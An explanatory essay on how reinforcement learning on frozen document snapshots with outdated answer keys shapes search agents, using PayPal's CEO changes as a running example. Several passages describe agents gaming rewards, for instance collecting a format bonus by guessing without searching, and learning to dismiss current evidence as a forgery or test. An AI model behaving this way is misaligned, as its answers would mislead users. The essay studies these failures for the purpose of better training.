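# Training AI agents on a frozen snapshot of the world

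## What it means for an agent's training world to be frozen

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. Before it answers a question, it can run a search, open a web page or execute code, then read the result and choose what to do next. Developers build an agent in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. The facts it can then state from its weights, without looking anything up, are its memory. During reinforcement learning, the model practises on tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely.

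The training world of a search agent consists of a collection of documents, a search tool that runs over them, and a list of questions with stored answers. Developers often copy these at one moment and use the copy for years, and such a world is called frozen. Researchers still widely train search agents on a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. As companies change their chief executives and footballers change clubs, the copy matches the real world less and less, which is called temporal drift.

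What an agent learns from such a world is an open question. It might learn to favour outdated facts or to distrust evidence from after the snapshot. Or it might just get better at looking things up, without learning anything about dates.

### From question to reward

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes about the simplest version of the training loop. The model receives a question and writes out some reasoning. To look something up, it puts a search query between two special markers. A program runs the query against the 2018 Wikipedia copy and pastes the top three passages into the text the model is working from. The model continues reasoning, searches again if necessary, and writes its final answer between another pair of markers. The grader compares that answer with the stored one as strings and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. This is an outcome reward, which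 depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess scores as well as a correct answer found by careful searching.

The reward then has to change the model. A common method is to let the model try the same question several times and compare the attempts with one another. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a published training recipe from Amazon, use sixteen attempts per question and give each one an "advantage", its own reward minus the average of the group:

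A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_16) / 16

If four of the sixteen attempts are right, they score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The update raises the probability of what the model wrote in the right attempts and lowers it for the wrong ones. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

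Rufus-Air also takes several steps to make the agent research an answer instead of recalling it. The agent can make up to 100 tool calls per question, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, scores its final answer against the stored one from 0 to 1. Before training, Chang and colleagues had the model try each question eight times without tools and removed any question it got right at least once, which was about a quarter of the set. They also gave no positive reward to attempts with fewer than two successful tool calls. They dropped a small bonus for putting answers in the required format because the agent had learned to collect it by guessing without searching.

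Chang and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in the rule. It checks that the tool calls ran, but it can't check that the answer depended on what they returned, so a memorised answer accompanied by a few unnecessary searches still earns the reward. This matters quite a lot for the question of ageing, because an agent can reach the same answer from memory or from documents, the two can have very different dates, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

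The passages that the search tool returns sit in the same running text as the model's own words, and a naive update would train the model to produce them too. Jin and colleagues mask these passages, so that the update adjusts only the probabilities of what the model itself wrote. With masking, their larger model averaged 43.1% on seven question sets, against 34.3% without it. Masking also means that the agent isn't trained to reproduce the 2018 encyclopedia, as it would be in pretraining. Any effect of the old snapshot comes through the behaviour and answers that earned reward. The final answer is the model's own text, though, so an outdated name there is reinforced in the same way as a current one.

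### Why developers freeze it

Researchers freeze an agent's training world partly to save money. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single pass over 30,000 questions can take about 720,000 paid searches. Freezing also makes experiments repeatable. Two training runs on the live web a few months apart use different pages, so nobody can tell whether the better result came from the better method. Partly for this reason, *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) trained its agents on ClueWeb22, a fixed crawl of the web from 2022. Changes to the documents can indeed obscure differences between methods. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), filling in documents missing from the 2018 Wikipedia copy changed scores more than switching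 between four training methods did.

Grading also requires answers that don't change. If an agent searches today's web but is graded against an outdated answer from two years ago, it scores zero for finding the correct current one. In principle, freezing the documents together with the answers avoids this inside the training world, but in practice the two often come from different sources and don't quite agree. Zhang and colleagues blame such mismatches for rewards that penalize correct reasoning or favor an invented answer that happens to match the key.

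The newest reason is safety. In October 2026, after a series of incidents, OpenAI announced that it would no longer let its frontier (most capable) models reach the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the following month, lists sandboxes (sealed computing environments) as its protection during the research stage. A sealed world can still be current, since a company could load a fresh copy of the web every week, but somebody would then have to update the answers every week and check that they still match the pages.

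### Five dates and one question

"Frozen" suggests a single date. A search agent's training and use in fact involve at least five, and they rarely coincide:

- the snapshot date, when the developers copied the documents;
- the date of the answer key, when someone last established the stored answers;
- the judge's knowledge date, after which a language model acting as grader knows little or nothing;
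- the agent's own training cutoff, after which its pretraining text contains little or nothing;
- the deployment date, the real day on which a user puts a question to it.

The question "Who is the CEO of PayPal?" shows what each of them does. Alex Chriss took over the payments company from Dan Schulman in late 2023, as Roberts (2026) recounts in *PayPal dumps CEO in surprise shake-up, poaches HP's top exec as replacement*. On 3 February 2026 PayPal (2026) announced that Enrique Lores, until then the head of HP, would succeed Chriss on 1 March. Chriss had already stopped being chief executive on 2 February, according to PayPal's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), its formal notice to the American securities regulator, and the finance chief, Jamie Miller, ran the company for the four weeks before Lores started.

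Now suppose a developer trains an agent on a web crawl from 2022, with questions and answers that someone wrote in mid-2024. The judge's knowledge ends in early 2025 and the agent's own in mid-February 2026, and a user turns up that August. On one timeline:

| Point in time | Which date it is | PayPal's CEO then | What the date governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Snapshot date | Dan Schulman | What the agent can find during training |
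| Mid-2024 | Date of the answer key | Alex Chriss | Which answer earns the reward |
| Early 2025 | Judge's knowledge date | Alex Chriss | Which answers look plausible to the grader |
| 16 February 2026 | Agent's training cutoff | Jamie Miller (interim) | What the agent can state from memory |
| 8 August 2026 | Deployment date | Enrique Lores | What the user needs to hear |

Four different people appear in that table as the right answer. During training, even a skilful search can find only Schulman, but the answer key lists Chriss. An agent that faithfully reports what its documents say therefore scores zero on this question, while one that ignores them and answers from memory may score 1. If the key dated from 2022 instead, faithful reporting would earn the reward, even though the answer is now years out of date.

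The judge's knowledge cutoff does less harm if the judge sees the stored answer and sticks to it. The cutoff begins to matter if the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, or if someone updates the answer key to Lores, a name that a judge with 2025 knowledge would connect with HP.

A recent training cutoff helps less than one might expect. Text up to 16 February 2026 would include two weeks of news about the change, but more than two years of pages that call Chriss the chief executive. A model answering from memory would quite likely still name Chriss, who by then no longer held the job. This agent's training data never describes Lores as the sitting chief executive, so the agent can only find him in that role by searching on the day.

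The question "Who is PayPal's CEO?" doesn't specify a date. A person who asks it means today, so the as-of date, the date for which the answer should hold, is the deployment date. In training, the as-of date is implicitly the date of the answer key. The answer to "Who was PayPal's CEO in June 2024?" doesn't change, so questions like it are safe to freeze.

Projects also differ in whether the agent's memory or its document library is newer. Jin and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024, on documents from 2018, so the agent's memory was newer than its library. Once an agent is in use, the web it searches is normally newer than its memory. "Trust the documents over your memory" and "trust the older fact" can therefore amount to the same rule in training but opposite rules in use. This makes it hard to guess what a frozen world teaches just from knowing that it is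 old.

### Two suspected habits, and a skill that may not age

Something like the feared failure happens in use. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, told GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with live web search, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model searched PayPal's site once with Chriss's name in the query, got eighteen results, opened none and confirmed that he was, although he had left six months earlier.

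A single case can't show whether a frozen training world caused this. The model may have relied on its memory, or it may have searched carelessly, with a query that was bound to favour pages about Chriss. Its training may instead have left it with a habit, and there are two possible habits that people easily confuse.

One such habit is preferring outdated facts. For example, an agent that sees a 2024 profile naming Chriss and a March 2026 article naming Lores chooses Chriss. It needn't have any belief about today's date. It could have learned the preference because the older value earned the reward in training.

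The other is disbelief in current evidence. Here the agent reads PayPal's announcement of February 2026, considers the date impossible or suspicious, and treats the page as a mistake, a forgery or part of a test. This can happen even if no older page competes with the announcement, because the problem is the agent's assumption about the current date. A world in which every document predates some fixed day might encourage that assumption. The agent could still answer "Lores" but express needless doubt, or it could abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks good evidence. A test that only counts outdated answers would miss both.

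The agent may instead learn only how to search. Splitting a question into parts, rewording a failed query and opening the page behind a promising snippet all work the same way in 2018 and in 2026. Masking the retrieved passages makes this more plausible, and some results suggest it. Coelho and colleagues trained a small model entirely on the 2022 crawl and then connected it to live search. Its average over seven question sets was 66.0%, up from 43.9% before any of this training and 55.2% after a preliminary stage in which it imitated a stronger model's searches. Chang and colleagues saw gains of three to five points on three search tests that used a search engine absent from the agent's training, and they took this as a sign of better searching in general.

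I would expect a search skill to carry over in this way even if one of the bad habits came with it, because these tests could hardly have detected the habit. The seven question sets that Coelho and colleagues used date from 2017 to 2023, so their answer keys are old too, and an agent that prefers old answers would lose little on them. The results also don't address a weaker worry, that an agent may not learn to compare the dates of two pages. That is itself a search skill, and a world in which nothing changes gives an agent little reason to learn it.

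The obvious experiment would train one agent on an old world and an otherwise identical agent on a current world, then give both the same conflicting evidence. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, and the existing evidence is less direct. Theory can show which habits a given reward would favour, but not whether real training produces them. Experiments compare agents trained on old, live or invented worlds, usually on questions whose answers have not changed. Studies of graders test whether an out-of-date grader marks current answers wrong. Tests on facts that changed after training come closest to the PayPal case, but the models tested have mixed and mostly undisclosed training histories. Measurements of the date a model assumes and reports from systems in use are mainly evidence about disbelief. Trials of remedies are also useful because if a habit disappears when developers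 change the training, the original training probably contributed to it.

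## Theory: what rewards from an old answer key can teach

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses what to do next. Quite different policies can lead to the same final answer, and so to the same outcome reward. Three of them matter here:

- Recall: give the answer that memory supplies. The agent may still run searches, but the results don't change what it answers.
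- Repeat: give the answer that the retrieved pages state, whatever memory holds and however old the pages are.
- Compare: check how old each piece of information is and where it comes from, then give the answer that holds for the question's as-of date.

If an agent remembers Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive and is asked in August 2026 who holds the job, it will answer Chriss under Recall. Under Repeat, it will give whichever name is on the page it happens to open. Under Compare, it will answer Enrique Lores.

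An outcome reward can't distinguish between these policies when the agent's memory, the documents and the answer key all agree. If all three give Dan Schulman as the answer, the agent answers "Dan Schulman" on every attempt and scores 1 each time. Equal scores produce no update, so the agent's mix of policies stays the same.

An agent that settles on an answer from memory and searches only to confirm it is still recalling, and Chang and colleagues' reward misses this because of the gap they acknowledged. But Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, compute the probability of the model's next step with the passages it has just retrieved visible, and again with them hidden. If the two probabilities are about equal, the passages made no difference. This detects recall, but it wouldn't separate repeat from compare, because both depend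 on the retrieved text.

### Which policy wins a tie

Such a tie can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran competently to the right and generally ignored the coin.

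In another of their experiments, the target was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually chose the gem, though nothing in the reward had favoured colour over shape. When two rules earn the same reward, the outcome depends on which is easier for the network to learn.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this. The paper calls a training situation non-distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal as well as possible also earns the most reward under the right one, so the situation never provides a signal against the wrong goal. Let α be the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals, and suppose that training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible. If rewards are between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues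 the wrong goal as well as possible loses at most 1 in each distinguishing situation and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, this agent meets the condition for stopping training.

The theorem shows only that the wrong policy can survive. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' own grid-world games, it did survive ordinary training when distinguishing situations were rare. In two of the games, these situations had to make up about 10% of training before the agent learned the right goal. In a third game, about 1% was enough.

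For a search agent, a question is non-distinguishing in this sense when the agent's memory, the documents and the answer key all agree. An agent that answers thousands of these questions from memory can score as well as one that compares its memory with the documents.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers instead of earning rewards, gives mixed evidence on whether language models learn to rely on the text they are given or on what they have memorised. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tested models on passages that contradicted what they had memorised. Early in fine-tuning, the rate at which one model followed the passage rose from 30% to 60%. It then fell to around 35%, while scores on standard tests kept improving.

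Examples in which the passage agreed with the model's memory seem to have caused the decline. At first, the examples that require the passage produce the largest errors, so they dominate the updates and the model learns to use the passage. Once it gets those right, the remaining examples dominate, and the model can reduce its error on them by relying on memory. Goyal and colleagues proved that this two-phase pattern occurs in a much simplified, one-layer model. When they removed the quarter of examples that a real model answered most easily without the passage, the decline almost disappeared.

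*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found the opposite tendency, towards repeat rather than recall. Fine-tuning Qwen3 models with more supporting text made them more accurate when the text was right, but generally less robust when it conflicted with the correct answer. Neither study used reinforcement learning, and it would be rash to predict from them which tendency a search agent would develop.

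### What the order of the dates changes

Memory, documents and key don't always agree, and when they differ the reward does favour some policies over others. Which ones depends on which of the dates is oldest. The PayPal question shows this with different combinations of dates:

| Situation | Memory | Documents | Answer key | Recall earns | Repeat earns | Compare earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
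| Snapshot older than memory | Chriss | Schulman | Schulman | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Snapshot as old as memory | Schulman | Schulman | Schulman | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Key older than the documents | Chriss | Lores | Chriss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the snapshot is older than the agent's own knowledge, the agent earns its reward by dropping that newer knowledge in favour of the older text. Jin and colleagues trained an agent in this situation, using the 2018 Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues found that one of its training questions asks for the rank of the Indian economy by nominal GDP. The stored answer is "seventh", although India had since risen to fourth. A model that knows a newer rank must still answer "seventh" to earn the reward.

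Compare scores 0 in that row on the assumption that the agent takes an undated question to be about today. If the agent worked out that the questions came from the same period as the documents, it would score 1. Zhang and colleagues regard this as guesswork, since the agent can't tell from the question which year the label belongs to.

Removing every question that the model can answer without tools, as Chang and colleagues did, is a common precaution, but it could make such cases more frequent. When the answer key is old, this filter keeps the questions on which the model's memory is newer than the key, because the model's up-to-date answers count as failures.

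If the snapshot and the model's training cutoff have the same date, the model can answer correctly from memory. The same is true of any question whose answer didn't change between the two dates, so this also applies to a good part of training on the 2018 Wikipedia.

An answer key does the most harm when it is older than the evidence, as when developers update an agent's documents but not the stored answers. If the agent's memory is as old as the key, it then earns more reward by answering from memory than by faithfully reporting what the documents say. Habitually searching for old pages would also earn more reward. An out-of-date judge can create the same incentive, and only experiments can show how far the effects of its verdicts extend to questions it didn't grade.

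The compare policy earns no more than the best simpler policy in any of the three rows. A frozen world can still reward it, though, if the documents differ in age. A web crawl from 2022 contains pages from many earlier years, so an agent that picks the newest page will sometimes score where one that ignores dates doesn't. An encyclopedia copied on one day offers far fewer such chances, because it holds one version of each article.

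*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) shows that training may not teach an agent to reject a false claim that many passages repeat. The researchers took the 2018 Wikipedia, left the passage with the correct answer in place, and added paraphrased copies of a false claim. With eight copies, a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously got right, which was four to five percentage points worse than the model it was trained from. It also searched less, about 1.9 times per question instead of 2.5, because it stopped once a passage stated an answer.

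With eight copies present, the agents in these tests gave the false answer in 25–34% of cases when they retrieved the original passage, and in 70–85% when they missed it. Yang and colleagues attribute the early stopping to training on clean collections, where agents gain no reward for searching past the first passage that states an answer. Two years of web pages naming Chriss partly resemble these copies, but those pages were once true, and the experiment gave the agents no dates to compare.

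The same reward also discourages abstaining. Exact matching scores abstaining no higher than a wrong answer, so even an agent that suspects its information is out of date will score better on average by guessing, as long as the guess has some chance of matching. Yang and colleagues trained a model this way and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted. The model abstained on 47% of these questions before training, but on only 3–14% within 100 training steps.

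### When memory beats search

Searching costs time and money, so some developers subtract a little reward for each search. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, tested a simple version in which a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.05 per search and a wrong one earns 0. Let m be the probability that the recalled answer matches the key, s the probability that an answer found with n searches matches it, and c the charge per search. Recall then earns more on average if

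m > s(1 − cn)

Suppose an agent gives a matching answer 90% of the time after three searches and 80% of the time from memory. With a charge of 0.05 per search, searching earns 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 on average and recall earns 0.80. The charge makes recall earn more than searching, even though recall produces a matching answer less often.

Both m and s are probabilities of matching the key, which may differ from the probabilities of being right. For a fact that changed between an old snapshot and the model's cutoff, m is close to zero, and no ordinary charge for searching makes recall worthwhile. When the snapshot is as old as the model's memory, m can be nearly equal to s, and a tiny charge is enough to make recall the better choice. If the key is older than the evidence, m can exceed s, and recall then earns more even when searching is free.

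A sensible agent would name the capital of France from memory but look up the chief executive of PayPal. If the snapshot is as old as the agent's memory, though, answering from memory works as well for chief executives as for capitals, so the agent can't learn from the reward which facts tend to change.

Lin and colleagues found that a penalty for searching does make agents search less, including on questions they couldn't answer from memory. A small Qwen model scored 33.2% on average with the penalty and 38.1% without it. Their results also limit the argument, because a larger Search-R1 agent trained without the penalty searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. So being able to answer from memory doesn't by itself stop an agent from searching, though this result doesn't show how the agent uses what it finds.

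An old answer key also causes problems for more selective search penalties. *SAAS* (2026) sorts questions by whether the model needs to search. If it doesn't, every search reduces the reward for a correct answer; if it does, only searches beyond a minimum reduce it. With an old key, a model that can reproduce the old answer seems not to need search. The PayPal question could easily be classed as one where every search is penalized, even though it is the sort of question an agent ought to look up.

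### One update, worked through

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for updating a model from such rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, as in the previous section, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose the key still lists Chriss and the agent searches documents that include the news about Lores. In eight attempts, it answers "Chriss" five times (reward 1) and "Lores" three times (reward 0):

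- mean = 5/8 = 0.625
- standard deviation = √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484
- advantage of each "Chriss" attempt = (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.775
- advantage of each "Lores" attempt = (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.291

GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to everything the model wrote in it. In the three "Lores" attempts, the update makes the model less likely to write the name, the query that found PayPal's announcement, and any sentence noting that the announcement was newer than the other pages. Over many questions, some of this cancels out, because good queries also appear in attempts that earn reward. The effect on the model's habit of trusting the newer page would not cancel out if that habit kept lowering the reward.

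Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. The update is therefore largest when the attempts split evenly between right and wrong. If all eight attempts say "Lores", there is no update, so the old key doesn't change an agent that is completely sure of the current answer.

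That safety is fragile, because an agent with a 5% chance of saying "Chriss" on each attempt will say it at least once in about a third of its groups of eight. A lone "Chriss" among seven "Lores" gets an advantage of +2.65. As the old answer becomes more common, more groups contain both answers, and training keeps favoring the old one until every attempt gives it. Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages in the earlier example to +0.375 and −0.625 but doesn't change their direction.

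Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the size of a penalty. Yang and colleagues show this for a penalty on wrong answers, in groups where every attempt either abstains or is wrong. The same algebra applies to a penalty of c per search if all eight attempts are correct, five of them from memory and three after one search each. The rewards are then 1 and 1 − c, and their standard deviation is 0.484c. The c cancels, which leaves advantages of +0.775 for recalling and −1.291 for searching, the same as in the example above. On such a question, a penalty of 0.05 discourages searching as strongly as the old key discouraged "Lores". The size of the penalty matters again once some of the attempts are wrong.

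### A past snapshot isn't a false one

The documents in a snapshot are old, not false, so rewarding answers drawn from them needn't teach an agent to prefer old answers. Schulman was PayPal's chief executive in 2022, and an agent that reports this from a 2022 crawl may have learned a good rule, such as "go by the newest page in the collection". On the live web in August 2026, the same rule would lead it to Lores. But "when two values conflict, take the older one" can earn the same reward on the same crawl whenever the conflict is between a page and a newer memory, so it is unclear whether training would teach the harmless rule.

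Developers could also fix the reward by putting a date in the question. An agent that knows about Chriss can then answer "Schulman" to a question about June 2022 without ignoring anything it knows. But it may still be able to answer from recall alone if its memory covers that month. Users also often leave the date out, so an agent has to learn to read an undated question as one about today. Training only on dated questions about the past gives it no practice at this.

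Most questions, such as what the capital of France is, have answers that never change, so an old key gives a wrong reward on only a minority of questions. But the three policies earn the same reward on the stable questions, and their rewards differ only on that changed minority. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. This suggests that a small minority of cases can be enough to teach the right goal, if those cases are rewarded correctly.

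Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume a reliable reward in the situations that distinguish the two goals. An old answer key violates this assumption because it rewards the outdated answer on the questions where the outdated and current answers differ. Adding more of those questions would then strengthen the wrong lesson. Zhang and colleagues' audit classed about an eighth of Search-R1's training questions as time-sensitive, which is more than the 1–10% that was enough to change the outcome in the grid worlds. The comparison is loose, since the grid-world agents were small networks learning a game from scratch. Before its first reward, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about people leaving their jobs and newer reports correcting older ones, so it may learn to compare dates much more easily than those networks would.

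## Theory: how to weigh an old memory against a newer report

An agent that compares its memory with a newer page still needs a rule for choosing between them. Logicians and computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed. In their account, how to choose depends largely on whether the memory was wrong all along or was right until the world changed.

### Revision and update

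In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) distinguished belief revision, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, from belief update, which brings beliefs up to date after the world has changed. Revision already had a standard set of rules, the AGM postulates, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed in 1985. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that these rules don't suit a changing world and wrote a second set for update.

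Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, explain both sets. In plain words, they require the following:

| Matter | Revision | Update |
|---|---|---|
| New information | The agent accepts it | The agent accepts it |
| New information that fits the old beliefs | The agent keeps every old belief and adds the new one | The agent may still drop old beliefs, but nothing changes if it already believed the new information |
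| Contradictions | The result is consistent unless the new information contradicts itself | The result is consistent if the old beliefs and the new information each were |
| Wording | Equivalent wordings have the same effect | Equivalent wordings have the same effect |
| Combined information | Learning "A and B" has the same effect as learning A and then adding B, if B fits the result | Learning A and then adding B yields at least every belief that learning "A and B" does. If learning A leads to B and learning B leads to A, both have the same effect. If the agent was sure of the old state, whatever it would believe after A and also after B, it believes after "A or B" |
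| Uncertainty about the old state | The agent changes its beliefs as a whole | The agent works out the change for each state it considers possible, then combines the results |

*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) works through Katsuno and Mendelzon's example, in which the last row matters most. You look into a badly lit room and see that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. You tell a robot to put the book on the floor, or to do nothing if it is already there. Afterwards you know that the book isn't on the table.

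"The book isn't on the table" is consistent with the old belief that exactly one of the two is there, so under revision you keep both beliefs and conclude that the magazine is on the table. But if the robot did move the book, the magazine was on the floor to begin with and is still there. Under update, you consider the two possibilities separately. If the book was on the table, the table is now empty, and if the magazine was there, it still is. So you correctly conclude that you don't know where the magazine is.

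If an agent remembers Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive and then reads that Enrique Lores holds the job, revision and update both give Lores as today's answer, but they differ about the past. Revision assumes that both statements describe the same unchanged world, so the memory must have been a mistake, and the agent loses its grounds for naming Chriss when a user asks about June 2024. Update allows the agent to conclude that Chriss had the job and then lost it.

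Friedman and Halpern trace much of this difference to missing dates, since a statement tied to a date can't stop being true. They show that once every statement has a date, update comes very close to satisfying the rules for revision. An agent that stores a date with each fact therefore avoids most of this problem.

The update rules also have problems. Aravanis shows that some operations satisfy all of them and still put the magazine on the table, because the rules allow a change to the book to affect the magazine. Friedman and Halpern point out that update always attributes a surprise to a recent change, so an agent that first reads about Lores in August would assume that he had only just taken over. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi (1999) compared the proposed update operations and considered only two satisfactory.

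A bigger gap is that the theory can't describe disbelief. Both sets of rules require the agent to accept whatever it learns, and Friedman and Halpern's model also assumes the agent knows what time it is. An agent that reads PayPal's announcement and rejects it, or thinks it is still last year, falls outside the theory and has to be described with probabilities.

### How long a fact lasts

*Probabilistic Causal Reasoning*, which Dean and Kanazawa presented in an early version in 1988, lets the probability that a fact still holds decay over time, at a rate that depends on the kind of fact. In its factory example, the probability that a truck is still waiting at the dock falls by 5% every 15 minutes, which leaves about 81% after an hour. Planning programs at the time commonly treated a fact as true until new information showed that something had ended it. The paper argues against this rule with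 the example of a newspaper left on a train. You can be fairly sure that it won't be there the next time you ride, even though you can't say who will take it or when.

If a kind of fact changes at an average rate of r times per year, and the chance of a change is the same at every moment, the probability that it still holds after t years is

P(still true) = exp(−rt)

The rates for three familiar facts about a company and its boss are wildly different:

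| Fact | Assumed rate r | Still true after a day | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chief executive | 1/7 per year | 99.96% | 86.7% | 24% |
| Share price | Once per minute of trading | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

When two pages disagree about someone's birthplace, one of them is wrong, but age is no reason to suspect the older one. This is a case for revision. A remembered share price, by contrast, is no guide to today's price, whatever its source. PayPal's shares fell by as much as 19% on the day the company announced its change of chief executive (Bloomberg, *PayPal Shares Plunge After CEO Announcement, Profit Miss*, 2026). The name of a company's chief executive falls between these cases, because a memory from last year is probably right but well worth checking.

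The rate of 1/7 comes from *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*, a report by the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates. It puts the average tenure of chief executives who left in 2025 at 7.1 years, which implies that about 13% change in a year. That is close to the share who left S&P 500 companies in 2025, which the same report counts as 59, or roughly 12%. Average tenure varies, though. *Global CEO Turnover Index*, by O'Kelley and Combe, gives 9.0 years for those who left in the first half of 2026.

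A constant rate is also a simplification. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) studied 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records and found that, for almost every kind of fact except chemotherapy drugs, values that had lasted a long time were less likely to change than newer ones. Chriss left after about two and a half years, and Russell Reynolds Associates found that the number of chief executives leaving after 30 to 36 months rose by 79% in 2025. An agent that knew his tenure, or how badly the shares had done, would have had reason to assume a rate higher than 1/7.

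Using one rate for everything is a much worse mistake. Karhade found that uniform decay performed 18 times worse than ignoring age. The agent system in *Springdrift* (2026) halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days by default. After a year without confirmation, 0.02% of the original confidence remains, whether the fact is a birthplace or a share price. At a rate of 1/7 per year, confidence that someone is still chief executive takes almost five years to halve.

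### The PayPal notice in numbers

Suppose an agent's memory ends in August 2025, when Chriss was in charge, and a user asks in August 2026 who runs PayPal. Before the agent looks anything up, the chance that Chriss has gone is

1 − exp(−1/7) = 13.3%

The agent then finds PayPal's notice that Lores is replacing him. How much this should change its mind depends on how much more likely such a notice is if the change is real than if it isn't. If the agent would find one 95% of the time after a real change and 1% of the time otherwise, the notice is 95 times more likely if the change is real. The 1% covers forgeries, mistakes, fiction and pages made up for a test. That is a high estimate for a notice on a large company's own website, so it favours the sceptic.

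Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. You multiply the odds before the evidence by the strength of the evidence:

- odds before the notice: 0.133 / 0.867 = 0.154
- odds after the notice: 0.154 × 95 = 14.6
- probability after the notice: 14.6 / 15.6 = 94%

The agent should answer Lores, perhaps after one more check.

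Now take a second agent with the same memory and the same view of company notices, which thinks it is still August 2025. It gives a change only a 0.5% chance, about what the formula allows for the first 13 days. The same notice has the same strength, but the result is different:

- odds before the notice: 0.005 / 0.995 = 0.00503
- odds after the notice: 0.00503 × 95 = 0.477
- probability after the notice: 0.477 / 1.477 = 32%

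This agent concludes that the notice is probably false and answers Chriss. Its arithmetic is correct, and it trusts PayPal's website as much as the first agent does. Its only mistake is the date. An agent that knew the date could also end up at 32%, but only if it thought the notice was about three times as likely to appear if the change was real as if it wasn't. Nobody could tell from the answer alone whether an agent had the date wrong or distrusted its sources too much, and the two problems need different remedies.

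Even a little doubt about the date makes the second agent much more likely to believe the notice. If it allows a 10% chance that a year has passed, reading the notice makes it 63% confident that the chief executive has changed. If it allows a 50% chance, it becomes 88% confident. The notice is also evidence about the date, because a change of chief executive is much more likely over a year than over two weeks. An agent that starts out 50% sure that a year has passed should be about 90% sure after reading the notice, even before it considers the date printed at the top.

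The exact turnover rate hardly matters here, since the first agent still reaches 92% with nine-year tenures. The result depends far more on the assumed 1% chance that a search turns up such a notice without a real change. If that chance were one in 10,000, even the agent with the wrong date would reach 98%. A wrong date therefore does most damage when the evidence is good but not overwhelming, such as a single search snippet. The damage is permanent if the agent is completely certain, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever you multiply them by.

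### Why "newest wins" fails

Believing whichever page has the latest date can fail, because old news can reappear as if it were new. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs one such case. A *Chicago Tribune* article from December 2002 about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company reappeared on a Florida newspaper's website, apparently with no date in the text that tied it to 2002. A Google News program indexed it, and an employee of a financial information company found it while looking for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service. On 8 September 2008, shares in United's parent fell by as much as 76% before Nasdaq stopped trading, and for a few minutes shareholders had lost more than a billion dollars.

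The Los Angeles Times article *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* reports that the employee had searched for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the story on a page with a September 2008 date. A search agent could easily do the same. The old story gave a clue to its age, because it listed United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at about $12. Facts that change quickly, such as share prices, can be very good for dating a page, even though they are useless as memories.

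The date that matters is when the thing described was true, which may differ from even a correct publication date. PayPal published its notice almost four weeks before Lores took over, so an agent asked in between should have named the interim chief, Jamie Miller. A company history published this year may be entirely about 1999, and an old page can be the best source for a question about its own period.

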